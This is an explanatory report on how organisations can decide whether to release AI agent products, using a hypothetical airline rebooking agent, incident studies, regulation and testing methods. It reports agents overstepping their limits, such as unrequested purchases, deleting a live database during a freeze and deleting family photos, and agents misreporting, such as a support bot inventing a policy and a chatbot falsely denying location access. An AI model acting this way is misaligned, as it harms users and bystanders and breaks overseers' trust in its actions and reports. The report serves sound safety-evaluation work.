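# Conditions for Releasing an AI Agent Product to Users

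## What a release decision for an AI agent has to settle

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in several steps towards a user's goal, using tools such as a browser, files or a payment account. Companies offer agents that write and run software, tidy folders, sort email and shop. An agent product is an agent packaged for users, with an interface, a set of permissions and an organisation responsible for it. Before users get the product, the organisation has to make a release decision, which is whether to offer it to them, offer it in a narrower form, or hold it back.

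Companies make the same kind of decision about chatbots, but an agent acts while its user is away, so its mistakes have often taken effect before anyone looks. A chatbot's bad answer can also do harm, but only once a person believes it or acts on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart, charging about $31 to his card. In another case, an agent trying out a gym's booking system removed a different member, who had no connection to the agent, from a waitlist. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place.

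Agents are also harder to test. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that an agent acts on its surroundings, observes what changed and acts again, sometimes for hundreds of steps, so an early misreading can spoil everything after it. The same test may pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the agent. There is no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough. Teams use their own rules of thumb, so a person has to judge when the evidence is sufficient.

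In a hypothetical example, an airline wants to offer passengers an agent that rebooks them after a cancelled flight. The passenger describes what they need, and the agent can search for seats, hold them and buy them. A search changes nothing, but a hold keeps a seat from other passengers while it lasts, and a purchase commits somebody's money. The airline has two alternatives to the agent. It could keep its existing menu form, on which passengers pick a new flight themselves, or it could use a fixed workflow with one model call. In that workflow, ordinary software runs the same steps in the same order every time and uses a language model at a single point, such as turning the passenger's message into search terms.

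### The model, the product and the companies behind them

The airline is releasing a rebooking agent, and the language model is one part of that product. OMB, the White House budget office, defines an AI model as a component of an information system in M-25-21, its memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. The rest of the product consists of the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, the limits on what it may spend, the points at which it stops to ask, and what the passenger sees.

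Most teams that build agents work on those other parts. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in live or pilot use. They found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of retraining them, and that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. The respondents came largely through Berkeley events and the researchers' own networks, and the answers date from 2025, so the percentages are only a rough guide to practice. The interviews also found that some teams keep old models running because a newer model can break an agent that worked with the old one. Test results therefore apply to a particular combination of model and product. If the airline's supplier swaps the model, some of the airline's evidence about its agent will be out of date.

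The company that builds the product may also be different from the organisation that offers it. The EU's AI Act separates the two roles, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent changes, describes providers as the developers of an AI system and deployers as its users. "User" here would ordinarily mean the airline that bought the agent, not the passenger. The buyer often cannot look inside what it has bought. OMB expects federal agencies in that position to test it anyway, by querying the service and observing its responses, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

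In a company, the head of the product or a small committee of senior staff usually decides whether to release an agent, with input from lawyers, security engineers and customer service. Practice varies, and often nobody records who made the final decision. Federal agencies follow a stricter process for their more consequential uses of AI. A reviewer who was not involved in development provides comments on the impact assessment to the person accepting the risk, who then signs. OMB wants these decisions made at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to assign them to officials who are accountable for the result the AI is supposed to produce.

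Organisations tend to give too little thought to the middle outcome, a narrower release. They can limit what the agent may do, who may use it, or for how long. The rebooking agent could search and hold seats but leave the purchase to the passenger. It could also go to airline staff first. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often started with staff, who are at hand to catch errors and whose errors have milder consequences. OMB similarly lets an agency run a pilot without meeting all the usual requirements if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt in and out where possible. The agency must still apply the requirements where practicable.

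### What 695 incidents show about agents in use

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how agents fail the people around them, using two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Both summarise publicly reported cases of harm or controversy and link to the press coverage. On 17 June 2026 they held 3,754 records in total. The group searched these for the names of 98 agent products, for the collections' own "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the linked reports. They excluded 135 because the system was not an agent, 52 because it had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the problem had not arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 incidents.

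The search missed some incidents. The group checked a random 280 of the records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the two collections hold about 230 further incidents. All 23 fitted the group's existing categories, which is some reassurance that the categories cover the other missed incidents too.

Two researchers sorted the incidents into twelve kinds of failure and recorded how much the system did on its own. "Low autonomy" meant that the user took part each time the system contributed, and "high autonomy" meant that the agent led while the user delegated, approved or watched. To check the sorting, both researchers coded the same 139 incidents separately. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure. (Kappa discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when two coders always agree.)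 However, 453 of the 695 incidents were low-autonomy ones, and many of these involve chatbots and voice assistants that few people would call agents. Wang and colleagues included them as a baseline.

Their central finding is that what users can know, see, stop and undo when something goes wrong depends on how the product is set up as well as on the model. Three of their cases illustrate this. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent two hours declaring its love for a journalist. The journalist could have closed the window at any time. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. The same year, Amazon's Kiro agent, working with an engineer's access rights, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The affected customers had never dealt with the agent. The group distinguishes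 these cases by how much the system completed between points of human involvement, whether any such point came before the step that mattered, and whether the effect was reversible. The group found all twelve kinds of failure at both levels of autonomy, in different forms.

That finding rests on reading cases side by side. The group did not test one model on the same task under two set-ups, although they recommend that evaluators do this. Most of the high-autonomy incidents also fall in the later years of the 2016–2026 corpus, so newer systems, rather than greater autonomy, may explain some of the contrast. The mechanism is still plausible. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, the same model would have given the journalist a list of egg prices.

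Wang and colleagues say explicitly that the study cannot show how common failures are. Press coverage probably favours severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and failures that a company catches internally seldom reach the public. The collections also don't record how often agents worked without trouble, so there is no way to calculate a failure rate, either overall or for any one kind of failure. The airline can use the study as a list of things to test for, but not to estimate how many passengers its agent would send to the wrong city.

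### Which official texts call for the decision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the most direct statement of what a release decision has to settle. *Manage*, the part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework (26 January 2023) that covers acting on risks, tells organisations to determine whether an AI system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. It adds that AI may be the wrong solution to the problem, and that organisations should consider workable non-AI alternatives. Under the framework itself, everyone involved in the system shares responsibility for the judgement, which NIST wants based on the risks, impacts, costs and benefits in the particular setting. The framework is voluntary, as the privacy group EPIC points out in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. It is also due for replacement. On 9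 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use for AI.

M-25-21 is binding, but only on federal agencies, and its strictest rules cover only "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment that states the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process. If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, OMB requires the agency to safely discontinue it.

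Whether an AI tool counts as high-impact depends largely on how the words "principal basis" are read. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office told agencies in August that AI which helps to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool which assesses and recommends candidates will strongly influence who gets the job, but would not be subject to the safeguards. The objection seems right where the review is hasty, because the personnel office's reading depends on officials actually reviewing the result independently, and their job title does not prove that they do.

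The EU AI Act has the widest reach, since it applies to companies as well as public bodies, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. For AI inside products already covered by EU product-safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. A system placed on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the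 law firm Cobalt.

The three texts probably would not require the airline to make a proper release decision for its rebooking agent, so the airline would have to hold itself to one. The airline is not a federal agency, and NIST's framework is optional. Rebooking is not among the fields that Cuatrecasas names, and under the amended Act a system whose only function is user assistance or convenience does not count as a safety component. The airline would still have transparency duties in Europe and would be subject to the consumer law that covers any ticket seller.

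### The four conditions

A release condition is something that the organisation must show to be true before release. For the rebooking agent there are four.

Passengers must understand what the agent will do and what it has done, and be able to limit, pause, stop, correct or undo its actions. The agent must serve them better than the menu form and the fixed workflow would. Named people must be responsible for it for as long as it runs, with the authority to change it or switch it off. The agent must not serve any group of passengers badly, such as those who need assistance at the airport, even if its average results are good.

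## Setting the conditions and the decision rule before testing

The airline cannot test its four release conditions as they stand. "Better than the menu form" could mean quicker, cheaper for the passenger or less likely to end in a missed connection, and the rebooking agent may do well on one measure and badly on another. Before testing, the airline has to choose what to measure, what result it will accept on each, and which mixed results will lead to a release, a narrower release or no release.

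### Why the thresholds come first

A threshold is the result an agent has to reach on a measure. A team that picks its thresholds after seeing the results can pick ones the agent has already met, often without meaning to cheat. For example, someone might notice that most of the failed bookings involved connecting flights, argue that the test had too many of those, and remove them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) warns that changing the criteria afterward is especially easy with language models, because most criteria for judging them are in ordinary prose and a small rewording can turn a fail into a pass. The researchers locked their full specification in a version-control system before collecting any data, so that any later change would show in the history. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists other ways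 a team can skew its results, including switching model versions after the first results, dropping inconvenient runs, retrying only the failures, and computing many measures but reporting only the best.

A team that measures ten things about its agent and announces whichever one improved is more likely to mistake chance for a real improvement than a team that chose one measure in advance. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, shows how quickly this risk grows. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one outcome. If a trial measures ten independent outcomes and the company may claim success on any of them, the chance of a false success rises to about 22%. The FDA therefore wants companies to specify every outcome and analysis in advance.

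Writing thresholds down early also exposes muddled thinking. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a pilot of its approval method at a global bank. Drafting the thresholds first revealed a pair of thresholds recorded in the wrong order, a step in which the model graded its own work, and an efficiency claim with no stated baseline.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that committing to a threshold early works only if the data do not exist yet, and that anyone can run a released model as often as they like before "committing". The airline would therefore need test cases on which nobody has tried the agent, such as cancellations that happen after the airline has signed off the thresholds.

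Once the postponed duties apply, EU law will require the test criteria for high-risk AI systems to be set before testing. The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, but doesn't specify numbers.

### Which measures, how high, and who decides

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, examine the Act's related requirement that high-risk systems achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". They argue that engineers cannot settle this level on technical grounds alone. Setting it means choosing which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold, and each choice involves a judgement about whose errors matter and how much.

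Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. One such app claims "99.8% accuracy", but melanoma is so rare that a program that told everyone they were healthy could score about as well across the general population. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary referral as one error each, so a team that chooses it treats the two as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. Recall, the share of real cancers that the software finds, shows how many it misses. The airline could make the same mistake by counting completed rebookings. That count treats a ticket to the wrong city as no worse than a booking the agent failed to finish, so the two need separate measures.

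The third choice, how to measure, depends on the test cases and on how many there are. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress that the cases must resemble those the system will meet in use, or the scores will mislead. For the airline, that means including days when a storm cancels half the timetable. On numbers, Ali and colleagues use a standard formula for the sample size *n*:

$$n \ge \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

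Here *p* is the expected success rate, δ is the difference the test has to detect, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With an expected rate of 85% and a difference of five percentage points, a team needs about 196 graded items for each measure, and four times as many if the difference is halved.

The right threshold depends on what the system replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software that takes over check-ups from dermatologists should outperform them, while software that adds to visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level. A developer who compares the system with people also has to choose which people, since the average practitioner and the best one set very different standards. If there is no existing procedure to compare with, the developer has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable. The airline can use its menu form as the comparison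 and count how often passengers who use it end up on a flight they did not want.

Rare disasters need a separate limit. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, advises setting thresholds scenario by scenario and reports that many teams in safety-critical work tolerate catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. Even if no catastrophic event occurs in testing, a team needs about 3,000 independent cases to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. For the most serious failures, it may be more practical to remove the agent's ability to cause them, for instance by leaving the purchase to the passenger.

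The company usually makes these choices itself. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after safeguards "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the EU's technical standards to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to providers, with enforcement agencies assessing those choices afterwards. Ali and colleagues have the business owner, the model's owner and a risk department separate from both agree on the thresholds before anyone sees results. This is a sensible minimum, but at the airline the two owners would probably want the launch to go ahead, so the risk department needs the power to refuse a threshold that is too low. None of the three represents passengers, and the airline could partly make up for that by consulting its records of complaints and refunds.

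### Three rules for combining the results

Suppose that testing produces several scores, $x_1$ to $x_n$, each between 0 and 100, and that the weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ add up to 1. The most familiar way to combine them is the weighted average:

$$A = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The organisation releases the agent if *A* reaches a set threshold. Under this rule, gains on one score offset losses on another at a constant rate. If the scores have equal weights, ten points gained on one make up for ten points lost on another, however low the second score already is. With four such scores and a threshold of 80, an agent that scores 100 on three of them is released even if it scores 20 on the fourth.

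The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

$$G = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_n^{w_n}$$

With equal weights, if one of an agent's scores halves, another now has to double to compensate, and the maximum score of 100 soon limits this. The agent with three perfect scores needs at least 41 on the fourth to reach 80. High scores can still offset a low one, but less easily than under the average.

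Separate floors rule it out. Each score has its own minimum, $f_i$, and the organisation releases the agent only if

$$x_i \ge f_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, gives a formal definition of a rule without offsetting, under the name "Right-to-Act". Each required condition $C_i$ equals 1 if it holds for a proposed decision *a* and 0 if it does not:

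$$D(a) = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } C_i(a) = 1 \text{ for every } i \\ \text{do not act} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

"Do not act" may mean waiting, passing the matter to a person or asking for more information. Lavi was thinking of single actions, such as an AI system suspending a user's account, but the definition works equally well when *a* is the release of an agent.

Lavi also proves that a weighted score is not equivalent to this rule. If one required condition fails but the other signals are strong enough to reach the threshold without it, the score allows a decision that the rule forbids. Lavi concludes that no choice of weights can fix this unless it makes the score work as a set of hard constraints. Raising the threshold can keep out agents that fail a condition, but it also rejects acceptable ones. For example, to keep out every agent that scores below 60 on any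 part, a four-part average with equal weights needs a threshold of 90, because three perfect scores and a 60 average 90. An agent with 85 on every part would then fail, even though it meets the minimum of 60 on each. Lavi's definition does not specify which conditions to require.

Some release checks let successes offset failures without stating any weights. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of its simulated tests, sends it to a human reviewer if it passes between 80% and 95%, and blocks it below 80%. A pass rate weights every test equally, so an agent that passes 95% of its tests is approved even if all its failures involve buying the wrong ticket.

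### Floors first, trade-offs above them

Two versions may both clear every floor, so the airline also needs a way to choose between them. The usual approach is to apply the floors first, then use a weighted score to compare only the versions that pass. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends applying caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, and minimum standards for audit evidence, before looking for the best available mix of success rate, speed and cost.

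Ali and colleagues set two thresholds for each measure. The lower one, the floor, depends on the harm a failure would cause and the safeguards already in place. The higher one is the level at which the organisation can expand use without extra controls. The team compares both thresholds with the pessimistic end of the result's confidence interval, so a lucky small sample does not count as a pass. If any result falls below its floor, the organisation rejects the system. If every result clears its floor but some miss the higher threshold, the organisation may release the system with restrictions or closer review, and with a deadline for reaching the higher threshold. At the airline, this would correspond to a narrower release.

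In the bank pilot, two models drafted sections of credit memos and both cleared every floor, so the choice between them depended on the weights. Gemini 2.5 made fewer unsupported statements (1.6% against 3.2%), while Llama 4 was better at catching the credit-policy items that a draft had to cover (95% against 80%). With equal weights, Llama 4 ranked first, by 2.59 to 2.45 on the method's index. When the team gave more weight to citations and unsupported statements, Gemini 2.5 ranked first, by 2.62 to 2.37. The bank's priorities could reasonably settle that choice, but no weighting could have made a model acceptable if it fell below a floor. The pilot did not record sample sizes, so its figures illustrate the method but do not establish which model was better.

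A decision rule also has to cover missing and unclear evidence. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release check for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, never treats missing evidence as a pass. Critical failures on a fixed list, such as leaking personal data, block release even if someone has mistakenly set the relevant measure to "report only". *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for test results too uncertain to pass or fail, and sends the agent to a person for review instead of blocking it. Ali and colleagues would collect more cases first. This seems better when more cases are available, because a reviewer looking at the same thin evidence can only guess.

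### A worked example from the ProofAgent Index

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index, the equally weighted geometric mean of four scores. The Evaluation score covers how the agent behaved in adversarial tests. Context covers the quality of its instructions, tool descriptions and guardrails. Compliance covers the evidence that it meets the applicable rules, and Governance covers matters such as ownership, monitoring and the ability to roll back a release.

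Bousetouane tried the index on twelve configurations, made by combining two fields (healthcare and finance), three language models and two set-ups, one bare and one with fuller instructions and controls. For each configuration, 25 test turns produced the scores. A separate test of ten turns, with different traps, then decided whether it passed or failed. Two of the configurations with the fuller set-up show how the three rules differ:

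| | Healthcare, weakest model | Finance, mid-sized model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 52.04 | 96 |
| Context | 92 | 72 |
| Compliance | 92 | 75 |
| Governance | 93 | 79 |
| Average | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| Geometric mean | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Every score at least 60? | No | Yes |
| Unseen test | Failed | Passed |

On the average, the failing configuration comes out ahead, because good instructions and good documentation make up for poor behaviour. The geometric mean removes its lead but leaves the two tied. With a floor of 60 on each score, only the configuration that passed gets through. The low Evaluation score was a real warning. In a larger run of 10,000 turns, agents with the weakest model and the fuller set-up failed on 52% of turns, against 0.5% for the mid-sized model. (Those turns were traps, so the rates do not predict failures in ordinary use.)

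The floor of 60 was chosen after seeing the results and is not part of Bousetouane's method. Any common floor from 53 to 72 would sort all twelve configurations correctly. Testing a floor properly would require writing it down before trying it on new configurations.

The index has its own blocking rules. Findings that trigger a block include prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach in the use of tools, missing mandatory compliance evidence and a model too weak for the level of risk. A block caps the final score at 64, one point below the minimum for a qualified release. The report also shows the uncapped score, so developers can see whether a blocked agent is improving. The cap changed no scores in this experiment, because all six blocked configurations had already scored below 57. The healthcare configuration in the table was not blocked. It was rated "Ready with caveats" and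 then failed the unseen test.

Bousetouane's evidence for the index is thin, with only twelve configurations, four of which passed, and each verdict was based on ten turns. The main result is an AUC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen failing configuration scores lower than a randomly chosen passing one 98% of the time, counting ties as half. In its comparison with simpler methods, the paper gives the Evaluation score alone an AUC of 0.80, but in its own table every passing configuration has at least 96 on Evaluation and every failing one has 52.04 or less, which would make the AUC 1. Bousetouane also works for the company that develops the index, as the paper discloses. The two configurations still illustrate offsetting well, since anyone can check the arithmetic.

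### The objection that floors are arbitrary and multiply

Any floor can look arbitrary. A floor of 60 excludes an agent that scores 59 and admits one that scores 61, although the difference may be too small for the test to measure reliably. But a weighted average also needs a threshold, as well as a set of weights. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a team that reports its measures separately still has to decide which matter most, and does so when it sets the thresholds. A floor at least makes that decision visible, and the team can defend it if it is based on the existing service's record. The team should also check whether moving the floor by a point or two would change the verdict. If it would, the team needs more test cases before it decides.

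The statistical objection is more serious. Suppose that an acceptable product has a 5% chance of failing any one test through bad luck, and that it must pass 20 independent tests. Its chance of passing them all is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So almost two acceptable products in three would fail. Real tests overlap, since an agent that misreads dates will fail several of them together, so the true chance of passing is likely to be between 36% and 95%. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify, which faces the same problem, decides whether to release a change. At least one target measure must improve, and tests must show that none of the "guardrail" measures has worsened by more than a set margin. If each guardrail test has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, ten independent tests have less than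 an 11% chance of all clearing it.

The simplest solution is to set few floors. Ali and colleagues accept that rejections rise with the number of floors, and they set floors only for measures linked to a material harm. With five tests instead of 20, the acceptable product passes 77% of the time. The airline might keep floors for wrong destinations, failures to stop when told and purchases the passenger did not approve, and leave speed and tone to the weighted score.

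Larger samples also help because they reduce the effect of chance. If an agent's true success rate is 93% and it must score at least 90% in testing, it has about a 4% chance of falling short with 200 test cases and less than a one in 1,000 chance with 800. Schultzberg and colleagues give a formula for planning tests that use several measures. To keep an 80% chance of approving a good change with ten guardrails and one target measure, a team divides the 20% risk of a wrong refusal by eleven, so each test can wrongly fail a good change at most about 1.8% of the time.

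A team can also allow a retest on fresh cases. If the acceptable product gets one retest for each test it fails, its chance of failing any given test twice is 0.25%, and it passes all 20 about 95% of the time. But a retest also raises a bad product's chance of wrongly passing a given test, for example from 5% to nearly 10%. The team should therefore fix the number of retests in advance, especially since a retest is easier to defend than a waiver when there is pressure to launch. The cases have to be new because developers who have seen the failures can fix those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

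Even with these remedies, floors will hold back some good products. Clinical trials involve the same trade-off. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a law firm's summary of the FDA guidance, requiring success on every outcome makes a false finding of benefit less likely but can make it easier to miss a real one. For the airline, a wrongly delayed agent leaves passengers with the menu form they already have, while a wrongly released one can spend their money on the wrong flight, so it makes sense to accept more wrongful delays. It is not yet known whether floors lead to better decisions in practice. Ali and colleagues predict that organisations using floors will later reverse fewer approvals than those using any weighted average of the same measures, but will make more conditional releases. They propose checking this against past decisions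 but have not yet done so.

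## Testing whether users understand what the agent will do and has done

The airline's first release condition is that passengers understand the rebooking agent and can intervene in its work. Testing understanding first makes sense because a passenger who hasn't noticed that the new flight leaves on the wrong day has no reason to stop the purchase or undo it.

"Understanding" is too vague to test as it stands. A passenger doesn't need to know how a language model works, or why the agent searched one route before another. They do need to be able to answer five practical questions:

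1. Is this an AI, and for whom does it act?
2. What can it reach, such as the booking, a payment card or an email account?
3. What is it about to do?
4. What has it done?
5. Is the result right?

The airline can check most of the answers against its own settings and logs. Whether the result is right also depends on what the passenger wanted.

### What happens when users cannot answer

In April 2025, customers of the coding tool Cursor found that switching between devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who contacted support got an email in which "Sam" called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI system that had made up the policy, and customers had not been told that they were writing to software. Some users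 reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and a co-founder eventually apologised on Reddit.

A customer who knew that Sam was software might have been more sceptical, but still would not have known whether Sam's emails stated company policy. The rebooking agent has a milder version of this problem, because passengers may assume that it is looking for the best flight for them when the airline has limited it to the airline's own flights. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Some people will miss even a clear notice, so the airline should ask test passengers afterwards who or what they were dealing with and whether the airline has to honour what the agent told them.

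Wang and colleagues place the Cursor case under "unclear agent role", which covers 88 of their 695 incidents. Their largest category, "boundary violation", has 261 incidents. It includes cases where users did not know what an agent could access, but they don't count these separately from cases where an agent did more than its user had asked. In one case, Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's.

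Another 38 incidents involve "limited visibility", where users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do. In one, from February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work on a user's files, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder containing about 15 years of family photos. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's later explanation that its script had removed what it took to be a separate, empty folder. The photos were not in the computer's trash, but Davidov recovered them through an iCloud feature. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records the case as an allegation because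 it rests on Davidov's own account.

Davidov learned what the agent had done because it told him, but he had misunderstood what it was about to do. A permission request that listed the actual folders might have prevented the loss, if the deletion was among the steps he was approving. It is unclear from the accounts whether it was.

In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the failure before it affected later work or other people. In one of these, a website-building agent made by Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the fault. An incident can belong to several categories, so the counts cannot be added to get a total. They also reflect press coverage, not how often agents fail. Undetected failures are probably the most undercounted, since the press cannot report a failure that nobody notices.

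### Why it is not enough to ask users

A questionnaire asking passengers whether they understood the agent would be the easiest test, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust the answers. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agent behaved, but 62.6% had also doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. Someone can consistently hold both views, but the interviews suggest that the 73% is too high. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain what they knew, described partial understanding or none. The researchers also caution that people usually overestimate their own understanding.

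The study also shows that users base their understanding of an agent mainly on what they can see, such as changed files, logs and results. About 74% of those surveyed review an agent's changes by hand, and 67% read its logs or displayed reasoning. Users are much less sure how the agent chooses its steps, when it will ask permission and what happens to their data. Because they rely so heavily on what the product shows them, errors in the display easily mislead them.

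Users also have trouble recalling agents' failures unprompted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure in how the agent had handled the task. When participants then read written scenarios, they recognised many failures they had not mentioned. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had brought it up unprompted.

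Participants also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds, those rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). These ratings are expectations, not measurements of what people notice. If they are even roughly right, a survey asking passengers whether anything went wrong would miss many of the most serious failures.

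### How to run a planted-error test

A more direct method is to put mistakes into the agent's work on purpose and see who notices. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did this with 36 people using a coding agent, and other teams can adapt its set-up.

The team first recruits people who resemble the intended users. For the airline, these are travellers with different amounts of experience, including some who will use a phone. The airline's own staff are unsuitable because they already know its fare codes. Each person then gets a realistic task. Where possible, they should describe their own needs, because people given a script will check the result against it, which real passengers can't do.

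Next, the team should plant errors that would matter in use and that a user could spot from what the product shows. If the new date appears nowhere on the screen, nobody can notice that it is wrong, and the airline can discover that the date is missing without recruiting anyone. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant six tasks and varied the order between participants. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and in two it had a defect that made the checks fail. The tasks with correct code are essential, because a participant who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The airline should therefore count how often passengers reject a good booking as well as how often they catch a bad one.

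A planted error has to look like a real one. If an agent misreads the requested date, its summary will probably present the wrong date as correct. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) prepared displays by hand for a study of a web-browsing agent. If the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display also showed the requirement as met.

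During the task, the team records whether the person detects the error, how confident they are in the result, and how long they take. The team has to define detection beforehand. For the airline, noticing the wrong date only after buying the ticket should count as a miss. Confidence matters because a passenger who doubts the result may look again or phone the airline, while a confident one will go to the airport on the wrong day. Time matters because passengers in a crowded terminal will not use a display that takes ten minutes to check.

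One planted date cannot cover all five questions, so the team can also pause the session just before the purchase and ask the user what the agent will do next, or ask at the end whether the agent could have charged the passenger's card. The team then checks the answers against the log.

The test should not involve real money. Participants should not know in advance that it contains errors, though the team should explain this to them afterwards. In the coding study, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. They may have become better at checking, but one said the results had made them suspect "a trap". Real passengers have no such warning, so a test on people who have already encountered a planted error will probably overstate how often passengers would catch one.

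### A clearer display raised confidence more than accuracy

Most agents already have some form of action record, a display of what the agent planned, did and found. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems and identified visible plans and actions as one of six recurring design patterns. They also caution that the displayed reasoning may not match what drove the agent's actions, and that a record can have too little detail to be useful or so much that users give up.

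Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of 12 people each to find a better way to show users what an agent had done. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows each step with text and screenshots. In the first study, participants gave it tasks such as working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

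The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because each design was tested on different tasks, and the participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a summary of the plan would not show the error.

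The third study compared the existing record with a redesign built around the list of requirements. The redesign marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant screenshots. Every participant judged eight finished answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

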